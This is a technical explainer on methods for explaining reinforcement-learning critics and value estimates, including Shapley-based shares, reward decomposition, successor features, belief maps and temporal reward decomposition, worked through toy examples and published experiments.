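At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign affects which way the car turns but not its return. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. A car that saw no sign would turn at random and get an average return of 4 instead of 9, and the two features share the difference.

The outcome shares depend on how the agent would act when some information is missing. If the car followed the arrow when it was visible and guessed otherwise, the direction would get all 5 at the second junction and the distance would get nothing.

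Outcome and prediction shares can have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves two possible codes. This clue has a positive outcome share because the agent uses it to choose the next guess. Its prediction share is negative because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code.

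SVERL's outcome game divides the return among the features that guide the agent's actions, so it doesn't answer the outcome question of what rewards would follow a state. *BXRL* notes that in the 2023 version, a feature can be central to how the environment works and still get zero if it doesn't affect decisions. In the running example, the agent walks to the chest or the coin with equal probability whether or not it has the key. Hiding the key from the agent wouldn't change its behavior, so the key would get an outcome share of zero, although the chest won't open without it.

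These shares are easy to misread. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the shares of the x and y coordinates in the Taxi game. They gave a plausible explanation for the swapped result, saying that y should matter more because seeing it kept the agent from trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, which carries a penalty. In the 2025 version, they correct the error and say that their explanation had considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

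Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's prediction shares average exactly zero over the states the agent visits, so these averages can't rank the features either. A ranking has to use something else, such as the average absolute value of the shares.

### The cost of an exact answer

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ groups, and each group requires an average over the states. The Minesweeper game in the 2025 paper has 16 squares and about 175,000 states, so there are 65,536 groups. If each average runs over every state, one explanation requires more than 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues describe this as the feasible limit for exact calculation.

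In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained networks to estimate the averages and the shares. In a Mastermind game with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. They also trained networks to explain behaviour in a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training converged, but nobody could calculate the true shares to check the results. A low training loss there means only that the network explains the approximate averages well.

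They also tried updating the explanations while the agent was still learning. Errors in the prediction shares rose sharply when the agent improved quickly, unless the explanation networks received at least ten updates per policy update.

### Rewards as the players

Now let the players be the chest and the coin, and let $g(C)$ be the value of K when only the sources in $C$ pay. If the policy stays fixed, the calculation is simple. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show that when the reward is a weighted sum of components, the action values are the same weighted sum:

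$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

State values follow the same rule, so each source adds the same amount to every group. Its Shapley value is therefore its share of the future reward, which is 4.5 for the chest and 2.7 for the coin when the agent chooses at random.

This no longer holds if the agent adapts. As an illustration, not a finding from any study, suppose the agent can choose freely at K and always picks the best route available. The value for a group of sources is then the highest value that any policy can get from them:

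$$g(C) = \max_\pi \sum_{i \in C} V_i^\pi(K)$$

With both sources or only the chest, V(K) is 9. With only the coin it is 5.4, and with neither it is 0. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{chest}} = \tfrac{1}{2}[(9-0)+(9-5.4)] = 6.3, \qquad \phi_{\text{coin}} = \tfrac{1}{2}[(5.4-0)+(9-9)] = 2.7$$

The coin gets 2.7 although the agent never collects it, because it would be the fallback if the chest were absent. (The coin's share was also 2.7 when the agent chose at random, but only because both calculations halve 5.4.) Other calculations give different answers for the same agent:

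| Calculation | Chest | Coin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share under the agent's actual policy | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Loss if one source disappears and the agent adapts | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Shapley value if the agent adapts | 6.3 | 2.7 | 9 |
| Best value from each source alone | 9 | 5.4 | 14.4 |

The last row adds up to too much because the agent can't walk both ways. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) explain in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that a learning method called HRA makes this mistake. It learns a value for each type of reward as if the agent would then pursue only that type. In one test, an HRA agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while the agent's values for the other moves counted both the treasure and some gold elsewhere.

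Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already warned that running Q-learning separately for each reward leads to worse overall behaviour. The remedy is to value every source under the policy the whole agent follows. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this "empathic" planning, as opposed to valuing each source under its own best policy or a random one. At K, the empathic values are 9 and 0, the same as the plain shares.

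### Which share deserves the name of provenance?

The plain share comes closer for a critic that has finished learning. Suppose the agent tried the coin a few times early in training and then settled on the chest. Those early walks put some of the coin's reward into V(K), but with a step size of 0.5, each later walk to the chest halves the amount that remains. Eventually almost all of the 9 comes from the chest. Tracing the updates therefore gives nearly the same answer as the plain share, with far less than 2.7 for the coin.

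The adaptive Shapley values also depend on whether the explainer groups rewards into one source or treats them separately. Suppose the chest again holds gold worth 7 and a gem worth 3, and we treat them as separate players. The Shapley values become 4.5 for the gold, 2.25 for the gem and 2.25 for the coin, whose share was 2.7 before the split, although neither the agent nor the rewards have changed. The plain shares are 6.3 for the gold, 2.7 for the gem and 0 for the coin, so the chest's contents still add up to 9.

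*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) similarly requires that actions which did not cause an outcome get zero credit. Applied to rewards, this rule would arguably give an unused fallback nothing. However, the credit an action gets under this method depends heavily on what the action is compared with. Walking to the chest earns 9, which is 1.8 more than choosing at random would earn. But the walk gets no credit when compared with this agent's usual behavior, because the agent always walks to the chest, even though the chest supplies the whole return.

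The adaptive calculations are still useful to a designer considering whether to remove a reward. If the chest were removed, the agent would lose 3.6, not 9. MacGlashan and colleagues define a related measure, influence, as how far the best action moves when one reward component is removed. A component can have a large value but little influence. For example, a bonus of 100 for leaving K in either direction would make up most of V(K) but would not affect which way the agent goes.

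Even the plain share describes the rewards that the current policy will collect, which may differ from the ones the critic learned from. In tic-tac-toe, the penalty for losing has a plain share of zero because a perfect agent never loses. Its adaptive Shapley value is also zero, since the best achievable value is zero with or without the penalty. Yet an agent that learned by playing would have learned to block from games it lost. Crediting those losses requires a record of training and a Shapley calculation whose players are training experiences instead of reward sources.

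## Belief maps and successor features

A reward source's share of a value is the discounted number of visits the agent will make to the source, multiplied by the reward per visit. A critic keeps only the sum of these products. An agent can also learn the discounted visits alongside its values, which gives a record of the future those values are based on. After training, an engineer can still estimate the visits from new runs of the policy and check whether they account for the critic's estimate.

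### Values as visits times rewards

Let $r(s)$ be the expected reward for the step out of state $s$. The value adds up these rewards over time:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(S_t) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big]$$

At each step the agent is in exactly one state, so $r(S_t)$ equals $\sum_{s'} \mathbf{1}\{S_t = s'\}\, r(s')$. Substituting this and swapping the two sums groups the future by place instead of by time:

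$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, r(s'), \qquad M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{S_t = s'\} \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big]$$

The table $M$ is the inverse $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ used to solve the Bellman equation. Its row for K holds 1 visit to K, 0.45 to A and 0.45 to B, so K's value is 1 × 0 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 = 7.2. The 0.45 is a discounted visit count, not a probability, and a certain visit eight steps away would count almost as much (0.43).

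Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced $M$ as the successor representation and showed that temporal-difference learning can estimate it. The aim was to improve learning, rather than to explain values, by having an agent apply what it learns about one state to others that lead to similar futures, even if they look different.

A table of visits to every state is impractical in a large world. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace states with features. Suppose that a list of features $\phi$ describes each step, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi^\top w$. The successor features $\psi$ are the discounted feature totals to expect, and the action value is their weighted sum:

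$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \phi_{t+i+1} \,\Big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

With one feature for opening the chest and one for taking the coin, the successor features at K, averaged over the two actions, are (0.45, 0.45), and the weights are (10, 6). If every possible step has its own feature, $\psi$ is essentially Dayan's table again. Barreto and colleagues point out that only the steps that give a reward need a feature, so two are enough here. If someone empties the chest, setting the chest's weight to 0 gives the new value, 2.7, without relearning where the agent goes.

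How much this explains depends on the features. The definition allows the reward itself to be the only feature, with a weight of 1. The successor feature at K is then 7.2, which is correct but only repeats the value. Features learned by a network are also hard to use in an explanation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a method that trains them to predict the reward and reconstruct the state. This training does not give the features meanings that people would recognise, and doubling a feature while halving its weight leaves every value the same.

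One set of features may also not cover every reward. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* notes that in a continuous space, goals of the form "be within a short distance of this point" would need infinitely many shared features. This is a bigger problem for using successor features to transfer to new goals than for explaining one critic, because that critic's reward events can serve as the features.

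### A map that learns beside the values

Yau and colleagues designed the belief map for explanation. For every state and action, it holds a table $H(s,a)$ of the discounted future visits to each state-action pair. Whenever Q-learning updates a value, a second update changes the map:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

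Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 at the current state and action and zeros everywhere else. Replacing $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ with the reward and $H$ with $Q$ gives the Q-learning update. Both updates use the same step size, experience and next action.

A version for state values reproduces the five training episodes of the running example, with a step size of 0.5 and everything starting at 0:

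| After episode | Visits to A in K's map | Visits to B in K's map | Visits times rewards | V(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.1125 | 0.225 | 2.475 | 2.475 |
| 5 | 0.39375 | 0.1125 | 4.6125 | 4.6125 |

The last two columns agree after every episode, although the values are still far from correct. After episode 5, V(K) is based on 3.5 times as many visits to the chest as to the coin, even though the policy goes to each equally often. A simulation would show the equal odds but not this imbalance.

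The map doesn't give the reward provenance. Its 0.39375 visits to A combine what the critic learned from opening the chest in episode 1 with what it learned in episode 3, and the map doesn't separate the two.

### Why the map and the values agree

Yau and colleagues call a belief map $H$ consistent if $H(s,a) \cdot R = Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, where $R$ is the table of rewards and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. They prove by induction that the map is consistent after every update.

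At the start, the map and the Q-values are all zero, so the two sides are equal. Now suppose that they are equal after update $i-1$. The next update changes one entry, and

$$\begin{aligned} H_i(s,a)\cdot R &= (1-\alpha)\,H_{i-1}(s,a)\cdot R + \alpha\,[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot R + \gamma H_{i-1}(s',a^*)\cdot R] \\ &= (1-\alpha)\,Q_{i-1}(s,a) + \alpha\,[r + \gamma Q_{i-1}(s',a^*)] = Q_i(s,a) \end{aligned}$$

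(The published proof for Q-learning drops the $\gamma$ from its third line. This is a slip, and the supplement's proof for a related algorithm includes it.)

The map and the values start at zero because the first step of the proof needs the map times the rewards to equal the values. Suppose that V(K) starts at 4 instead, while the map, V(A) and V(B) start at 0. The map can't account for the 4. Each visit to K halves the unexplained part, which leaves 0.125 after five visits. If V(A) also started too high, bootstrapping would carry some of that excess to K. Any other starting point that satisfies the equality would work, but zero satisfies it for every reward table. With a random start, the equality doesn't always hold at first, although the map still converges to the true visits.

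The proof also assumes that a state and action always give the same reward. In blackjack, standing on the same hand can win or lose, so Yau and colleagues added four end states (bust, won, drawn and lost). A reward that changes during training causes a harder problem. If the chest gives a reward of 10 for a while and then 5, V(K) reflects both rewards, but the map records only visits. In general, no single reward for the chest will then reproduce all the values.

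Belief maps are also large. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so a Q-table holds 3,000 numbers and a full map holds 9 million.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

In the blackjack experiment, the player can only draw a card or stop, and the deck never runs out. For a player with 10 facing a dealer's 7, the map shows that the agent expects to keep drawing until its total is high. The map has a second peak at 20, because tens and face cards all count as 10.

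When the player has 7 and the dealer shows a 5, the pessimistic agent's map gives too much weight to going bust. The agent's small, fixed set of training hands could cause this. Suppose the set includes five draws on a total of 15, and four of them went bust. Repeated training on these hands pushes both the Q-value and the map toward an 80 percent chance of going bust, although the real chance is 7 in 13, or 54 percent. A simulation can't reveal the agent's 80 percent estimate because it draws from the real deck.

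Yau and colleagues checked the proof numerically on cartpole. They recovered the Q-table for the agent's 162 coarse bins from the belief map, and it matched the original except for rounding errors.

Subtracting one action's map from another's shows what the agent expects to change if it switches. At K, the difference between setting off for the chest and for the coin is +0.9 visits to A and −0.9 to B. Multiplying by the rewards gives 9 − 5.4 = 3.6, the gap between the two Q-values. In Taxi, such a comparison revealed an inferior action that would have left the car stuck. Early in a trip, the Taxi maps overlay several possible routes, which narrow to one as the car gets closer to its goal.

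The supplement includes two cartpole comparisons for the same binned state, number 79, one for an agent trained with Monte Carlo and one for an agent trained with Q-learning. The Monte Carlo agent's maps support moving right, because moving left risks drifting toward the edge, while the Q-learning agent's maps support moving left, because moving right risks failure. Each explanation sounds sensible and may be faithful to its own agent, but a reader can't learn from either one which move is better.

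### What neural networks change

The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks. Yau and colleagues attribute this to random initialisation, which makes the values and the map disagree from the start. Starting both networks at zero wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the induction holds only if each update mixes old and new estimates in the same proportions for the values and the map. In Yau and colleagues' cartpole experiment, the value network has two hidden layers and the map network has three larger ones, so the same experience changes their outputs by different amounts.

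In Taxi, the deep agent's comparisons were noticeably fuzzier than the tabular agent's but showed similar intentions. An engineer can measure how far the map disagrees with the Q-value by calculating $Q(s,a) - H(s,a)\cdot R$ for each state and action. A large remainder shows that the map doesn't account for the value, but a small one is weaker evidence that the map is accurate, because predicting too many visits to the chest can cancel out predicting too few to the coin.

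Yau and colleagues suggest making belief maps smaller by counting visits to concepts, such as chess positions where a knight is pinned, instead of visits to individual states. The map would then be a set of named successor features. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have done little analysis of whether successor features converge when a network estimates them.

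*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also trains its explainers alongside the agent, with one "influence predictor" for each source of reward. Each predictor estimates how much of its source the agent would receive if it always acted to get the most of it, counting penalties as positive amounts. At K, the predictions would therefore add up to too much, as HRA's values do. They measure how strongly each source could affect the agent, so they don't divide the critic's estimate among the sources.

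### Starting from a frozen critic

Most trained agents come without a belief map. An engineer can still estimate successor features for the finished policy and test them against the critic:

1. Freeze the critic and the policy.
2. Choose features that mark the reward events, such as opening the chest.
3. Run the policy from many states, recording the features and rewards at every step.
4. Estimate $\psi(s)$ by averaging the discounted feature totals, or train a network to predict them.
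5. Estimate the weights $w$ by finding the weighted sum of features that best matches the immediate rewards.
6. Calculate the gap between the critic's output $\hat V(s)$ and the product:

$$\Delta(s) = \hat V(s) - \psi(s)^\top w$$

Step 5 is an ordinary linear regression. Step 4 is usually harder, because the totals depend on everything that can follow a state. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) avoids learning the totals by choosing features whose expected value is always $\lambda$ times as large one step later. The discounted total of such a feature $\phi$ is $\phi/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. This makes the totals easy to compute, but the features needn't correspond to a chest, a coin or any other recognizable object.

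Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, carry out much of this procedure. They trained a policy on a version of Taxi with fuel and random traffic delays, and then trained separate explainers to predict events under it, such as picking up the passenger or running out of fuel. If each event $k$ always gives the same reward $r_k$, and $\mu_k$ is the discounted number of times it will happen, then

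$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_k r_k\,\mu_k(s,a)$$

The explainers learn each event's probability at each future step, and adding these up with discounting gives $\mu_k$.

They compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones for the states visited in 10,000 episodes. For the actions the policy chose, the mean squared error was below 0.0005 for every event. At worst, though, the probability of running out of fuel at a given step was off by about 0.17. Running out carries a 100-point penalty, so this error changes the value by about 17 points, nearly as much as the 20-point reward for delivering the passenger. An explanation can therefore be accurate on average but seriously wrong about one state. These errors are measured against the true future under the policy. To finish the gap test, someone would also have to compare the reconstructed values with the agent's own Q-values.

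### What a gap can mean

In the running example, a gap of 4.5 at K could have at least three causes:

| What happened | Visits to A and B | Rewards at A and B | Product | Critic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45, 0.45 | 10, 6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Someone emptied the chest | 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| The policy now visits an empty corridor instead of the chest | 0, 0.45 | Unseen, 6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
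| The critic learned the wrong value | 0.45, 0.45 | 10, 6 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 4.5 |

The gap could come from a reward that has stopped, a policy that has changed or an error in the critic, and its size doesn't show which. Old records can help identify the cause. If multiplying the current visits by the rewards from training closes the gap, a change in the rewards is a good explanation. If running an older copy of the policy closes it, the critic is probably out of date. If neither does, the critic may never have been accurate.

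Critic error is common and can produce large gaps on its own. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) compares critics' estimates with the average return of 25 runs in simulated robotics tasks. DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, noticeably overestimated the return in most of the tasks.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a different pattern in critics for language models. Their model solves mathematics problems and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the same model complete it several times and measured how often the final answer was correct. This success rate often changed sharply from one point in a solution to the next, while the critic's estimate stayed almost flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The policy and the rewards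 were current, so the gap can't be explained by either being out of date.

One cause Li and colleagues identify is that training compares every estimate within a solution with the same final result. Suppose a solution succeeds, for a reward of 1, and the critic's estimates at two points were 0.1 and 0.9. The mean squared error is 0.41. Two estimates of 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25, and the difference of 0.16 is the variance of the first pair. The loss on a single solution therefore penalises variation between estimates, although with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true success rates would still minimise the total loss. When they trained the critic on only a few widely spaced points in each solution, its squared error fell by 36 percent at the point 30 percent of the way through, by 11 percent at 60 percent and by 21 percent at 90 percent.

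Even a gap of zero doesn't show that the critic's forecast is right. If someone empties the chest and raises the coin's reward to 16, the product is still 0.45 × 16 = 7.2. The critic from the world where K always leads to the chest would also pass the test. Small gaps may be noise, since half of the runs from K return 9 and half return 5.4, which gives the average of 100 runs a standard error of 0.18.

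*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) makes a similar comparison within one agent that has both a critic and a learned model of its environment. The agent runs the model forward for a few steps, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the critic to value the state it reaches. Estimates from different numbers of steps should agree, and the paper treats disagreement as a sign that the agent has learned too little about the state. The comparison needs no new runs in the environment. But it doesn't show which estimate is wrong, and the estimates will also agree if the model and critic share a mistake.

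### Does this improve on plain simulation?

Successor features may add nothing when measuring the gap between the critic's value and the average return. If the rewards are exactly a weighted sum of the features, and $\psi$ is the average over a set of runs, then $\psi^\top w$ is exactly the average discounted return of those runs. Anyone with a simulator can calculate that return directly and subtract it from the critic's output. The same runs also show how much of the return came from the chest and how much from the coin.

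Forward simulation is itself an explanation method. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) turns a user's question about an alternative action into a second policy, then simulates both policies and compares the consequences. In a small pilot survey, users preferred explanations of whole policies to explanations of single actions, which is evidence about the explanations' plausibility but not their faithfulness.

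Ruggeri and colleagues object that this method shows only the most likely future and needs a model of the environment. If the agent went to the chest 60 percent of the time, the most likely run from K would never include the coin. Averaging many runs solves the first problem but still requires a model, and small errors in a learned model can build up over a long simulation. Explainers that learn from recorded experience avoid both problems and can estimate visits for states that no run started from, but their own prediction errors are another possible cause of a gap.

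*TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to answer questions about reinforcement learning agents, uses simulation to avoid retraining the agent. It contrasts this with the approach of Ruggeri and colleagues, but their explainers also leave the finished policy unchanged. In practice, the choice depends on whether you have a simulator or enough recorded experience to train an explainer.

### Reading visits from the values

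Simulation and fitted successor features both describe the policy's real future, and neither uses the critic until the final comparison. P-learning, a method from *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, instead starts from an agent's Q-values, policies and known rewards, and adjusts an estimate of the environment's dynamics until the Bellman equation holds. Combining those dynamics with the policy gives the expected state visits.

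In a deterministic world with finitely many states, the method reduces to matching each action to the next state whose arrival reward plus discounted value equals the action's Q-value. Setting off for the chest from K has a Q-value of 9. Arriving at A gives no reward, and 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the same sum for B is 5.4, so the action must lead to A. One goal is enough for almost all reward functions. The chain that Yau and colleagues use in their impossibility argument is an exception, because its two middle states have the same value and the explainer can't tell them apart.

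P-learning can extract accurate dynamics even from poor Q-values. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, an agent trained on four goals had a normalised squared error of 0.57 in its Q-values, but the dynamics extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Extraction is harder in random environments, where a single reward function may leave the dynamics undetermined even if the explainer has Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

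This matters for the blackjack agent, which has one reward function and a random deck. The Reacher experiment compares the extracted dynamics with the real ones. An experimenter could test the method as an explanation of a critic by applying it to agents with known belief maps and checking whether it recovers their mistakes, such as overestimating the chance of going bust.

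## Splitting a value by the time and source of future rewards

Belief maps and successor features count future visits, so explaining a value with them still requires multiplying those counts by rewards. A critic can instead output its estimate in pieces, measured in units of reward, with one piece for each future time step or each source of reward. If it does this from the start of training, its value is the sum of the pieces. Most trained critics have a single output, so researchers retrain them or train extra networks beside them to get the pieces. It is then unclear whether the pieces describe the original critic's forecast or that of the retrained critic or extra networks.

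### A drone with two routes

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. The discount factor is 0.95 per step. The drone reaches the chest at the fourth step, so flying up is worth 0.95⁴ × 4 = 3.26. It collects one coin at each step on the way down, so flying down is worth 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52. Both routes give 4 points in total, and their values differ only because of when the rewards arrive.

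Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces each value with a list. Flying up becomes [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] and flying down becomes [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]. In general, the network has $N+1$ outputs per action. The first $N$ each predict the discounted reward of one future step, and the last predicts everything after that:

$$q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^i R_{t+i+1} \mid s,a] \;\; (i < N), \qquad q_N(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i+1} \,\Big|\, s,a\Big]$$

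These add up to the ordinary Q-value because the expectation of a sum of rewards equals the sum of their expectations, even if the rewards depend on each other. We can't recover the list from the Q-value alone, because many lists have the same total. For example, a Q-value of 3.52 would also fit a single reward of 3.71 in place of the first coin.

### The shifted loss

Towers and colleagues tried training such a network by applying ordinary Q-learning to the sum of its outputs, but the individual outputs did not converge to the expected rewards. This is probably because the loss constrains only the sum, just as the rewards in CoinRun constrained only the combined effect of the coin and the wall.

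They gave each output its own target instead. A reward three steps from now will be two steps away once the agent reaches the next state $s'$, so each output learns from its neighbour there:

$$\begin{aligned} q_0(s,a) &\leftarrow R \\ q_i(s,a) &\leftarrow \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a^*) \qquad (0 < i < N) \\ q_N(s,a) &\leftarrow \gamma\,[\,q_{N-1}(s',a^*) + q_N(s',a^*)\,] \end{aligned}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest total in $s'$. The targets add up to $R + \gamma \sum_i q_i(s',a^*)$, the usual Q-learning target. In a table that starts at zero, the sum of the list would therefore match the ordinary Q-value after every update, as with a belief map, but this is not guaranteed with a neural network.

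Covering a long horizon one step at a time takes many outputs, so the method can also group steps. Six outputs of five steps each cover the same 30 steps as 30 single-step outputs, but with less precise timing. The final output can still hold most of the value, and it doesn't show when its rewards arrive. With a discount of 0.99 and $N = 40$, an agent that earns 1 on every step has a value of 100, and 67 of that falls in the final output.

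### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues applied the method to pretrained DQN agents for three Atari games. DQN agents choose actions by their Q-values and have no separate actor. For each agent, they trained a student network with the longer output, first on the pretrained agent's stored experience and then on 4 million new steps of play. An extra term in the loss pushed the student's policy toward the pretrained agent's.

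The change did not lower scores. With $N = 25$, the students scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for their teachers. The students also had more training, so their higher scores don't show that decomposition improves play. Training ran about 10 percent slower, and larger values of $N$ did not noticeably hurt performance.

For the explanations, they used students with $N = 40$. In one Space Invaders frame, the student predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two predictions were sharp peaks at 6 and 15 steps, while the third and fourth were spread over several steps, possibly because the agent was less certain of their timing. In a Seaquest frame, they compared firing immediately with doing nothing. Each action had one spike in expected reward that the other lacked, and then the predictions converged, which suggests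 that waiting would only delay the same reward.

Towers and colleagues also drew a separate saliency map for each output using Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. In a Breakout frame, the map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, and the map for the reward 40 steps later highlighted the bricks more than the ball. An ordinary saliency map would blend the two. The pattern is reasonable because the ball will have moved many times in 40 steps, but most of the bricks will still be there. But they judged the maps and timings by what they knew of the games, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. The maps also describe the student's network, not the teacher's.

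### When is not the same as what

The timing of a reward doesn't show which source it came from. In the running example, the list for K is [0, 7.2] because the chest and the coin both give their rewards one step after the agent leaves K.

A later user study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), ran into this problem. Towers, Du and colleagues trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every step it stayed alive. The researchers showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent had.

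People who saw a summary of the expected rewards over the next 40 steps chose correctly 34.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Most of the gain came from the agent whose goal was to lose a life. People identified it 50.5 percent of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards, and averaged about 30 percent for the other three. With short videos of how the agent had acted in similar situations, people chose correctly 53.0 percent of the time. Even people who felt very confident about an answer based on a reward summary were right only 35.5 percent of the time.

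The taxi explainers that Ruggeri and colleagues trained split values by both time and source, which avoids the ambiguity. With 10 units of fuel, they predict that the taxi will pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, they predict that it will refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18. A list of the total reward expected at each step would show the delay but not the stop for fuel.

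*TalkToAgent* uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code so that the function returns each component separately, and treats these components as the sources. This requires access to both the reward code and a simulator.

### Recording the sources from the start

A designer who knows the reward components in advance can give the critic one output for each. Juozapaitis and colleagues do this with a method called drQ. It first finds the action $a^+$ with the highest total value in the next state, then updates every component using that action:

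$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\,], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

They prove that when the values are stored in a table, each component converges to its true share under the optimal policy. In a small grid world, where they could calculate the exact shares, the error of a neural network version fell almost to zero, while the error of HRA, which lets each component pick its own best action, stayed large.

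The components also revealed problems that a total would hide. In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a small spacecraft, the designers' extra rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad determined almost all decisions, while the rewards for landing safely or crashing hardly mattered. In the HRA agent, some components that could only give penalties had large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to small errors early in training that bootstrapping had amplified.

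Some recent systems keep separate values to improve learning. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training robots, learns one value function for each reward term, and *VaDar* (2026) learns one for each subgoal. An engineer could also use these separate values for explanation. *VaDar* changes the weights on its values as the agent completes subgoals, so an explanation would have to include the current weights.

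### Predictors trained beside the agent

The influence predictors in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, leave the agent's own network alone. The predictor for source $c$, written $U_c$, learns from the agent's experience:

$$U_c(s,a) \leftarrow |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

The predictors in the paper's first experiment use a discount of 0.5, while the agent uses 0.99. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds 0.90 to the agent's value but only 0.001 to the predictor's. The predictors therefore mainly measure how near each source of reward is, rather than how much it contributes to the agent's value.

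In that experiment, an agent crosses a small grid to a green goal while avoiding dangerous objects. If a user asks why it didn't go the other way, a simulator runs both routes. The method averages each predictor along each route and turns the differences into a sentence, for example that going down would take the agent near the dangerous blue obstacles.

The user study had 81 participants, divided among four conditions. Each person predicted the agent's route in three episodes without knowing which objects were dangerous. The experimenters set up the first episode so that everyone guessed wrong and had something to learn from the explanation. In the next two, 85.7 percent of those who saw the new explanations were right both times, compared with 66.7 percent of those who saw average Q-values, 63.2 percent of those who saw a heatmap of values, and 55 percent of those who saw no explanation.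 With about 20 people per group, only the difference between the new explanations and no explanation was statistically significant.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They scored each action by subtracting the negative predictors from the positive ones, then checked whether the agent had chosen the highest-scoring action. It had done so in 72 percent of cases, and in 83 percent of cases in states where at least one predictor was strong.

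A second experiment used Crafter, with 15 predictors and a reward of 50 for the diamond. The combined predictions differed from the agent's values by 3.13 percent on average. This match is much closer, probably because the predictors used the same discount as the agent and learned from the agent's own play, and values learned under a shared policy should add up. But the diamond dominates the total. Near the diamond, a 3 percent error is about 1.5 points, which is more than the reward for any other achievement, so the predictions for smaller rewards could be badly wrong without changing the average difference much.

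### Does the student speak for the original?

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, acknowledges that it is hard to confirm whether information extracted from a trained network accurately reflects how it makes decisions. He presents temporal reward decomposition as a way around this problem because it changes the agent to output the information itself. This works for the modified agent (the student), which acts on the sum of its outputs. Explaining the original agent (the teacher) still requires assuming that its value breaks down in the same way.

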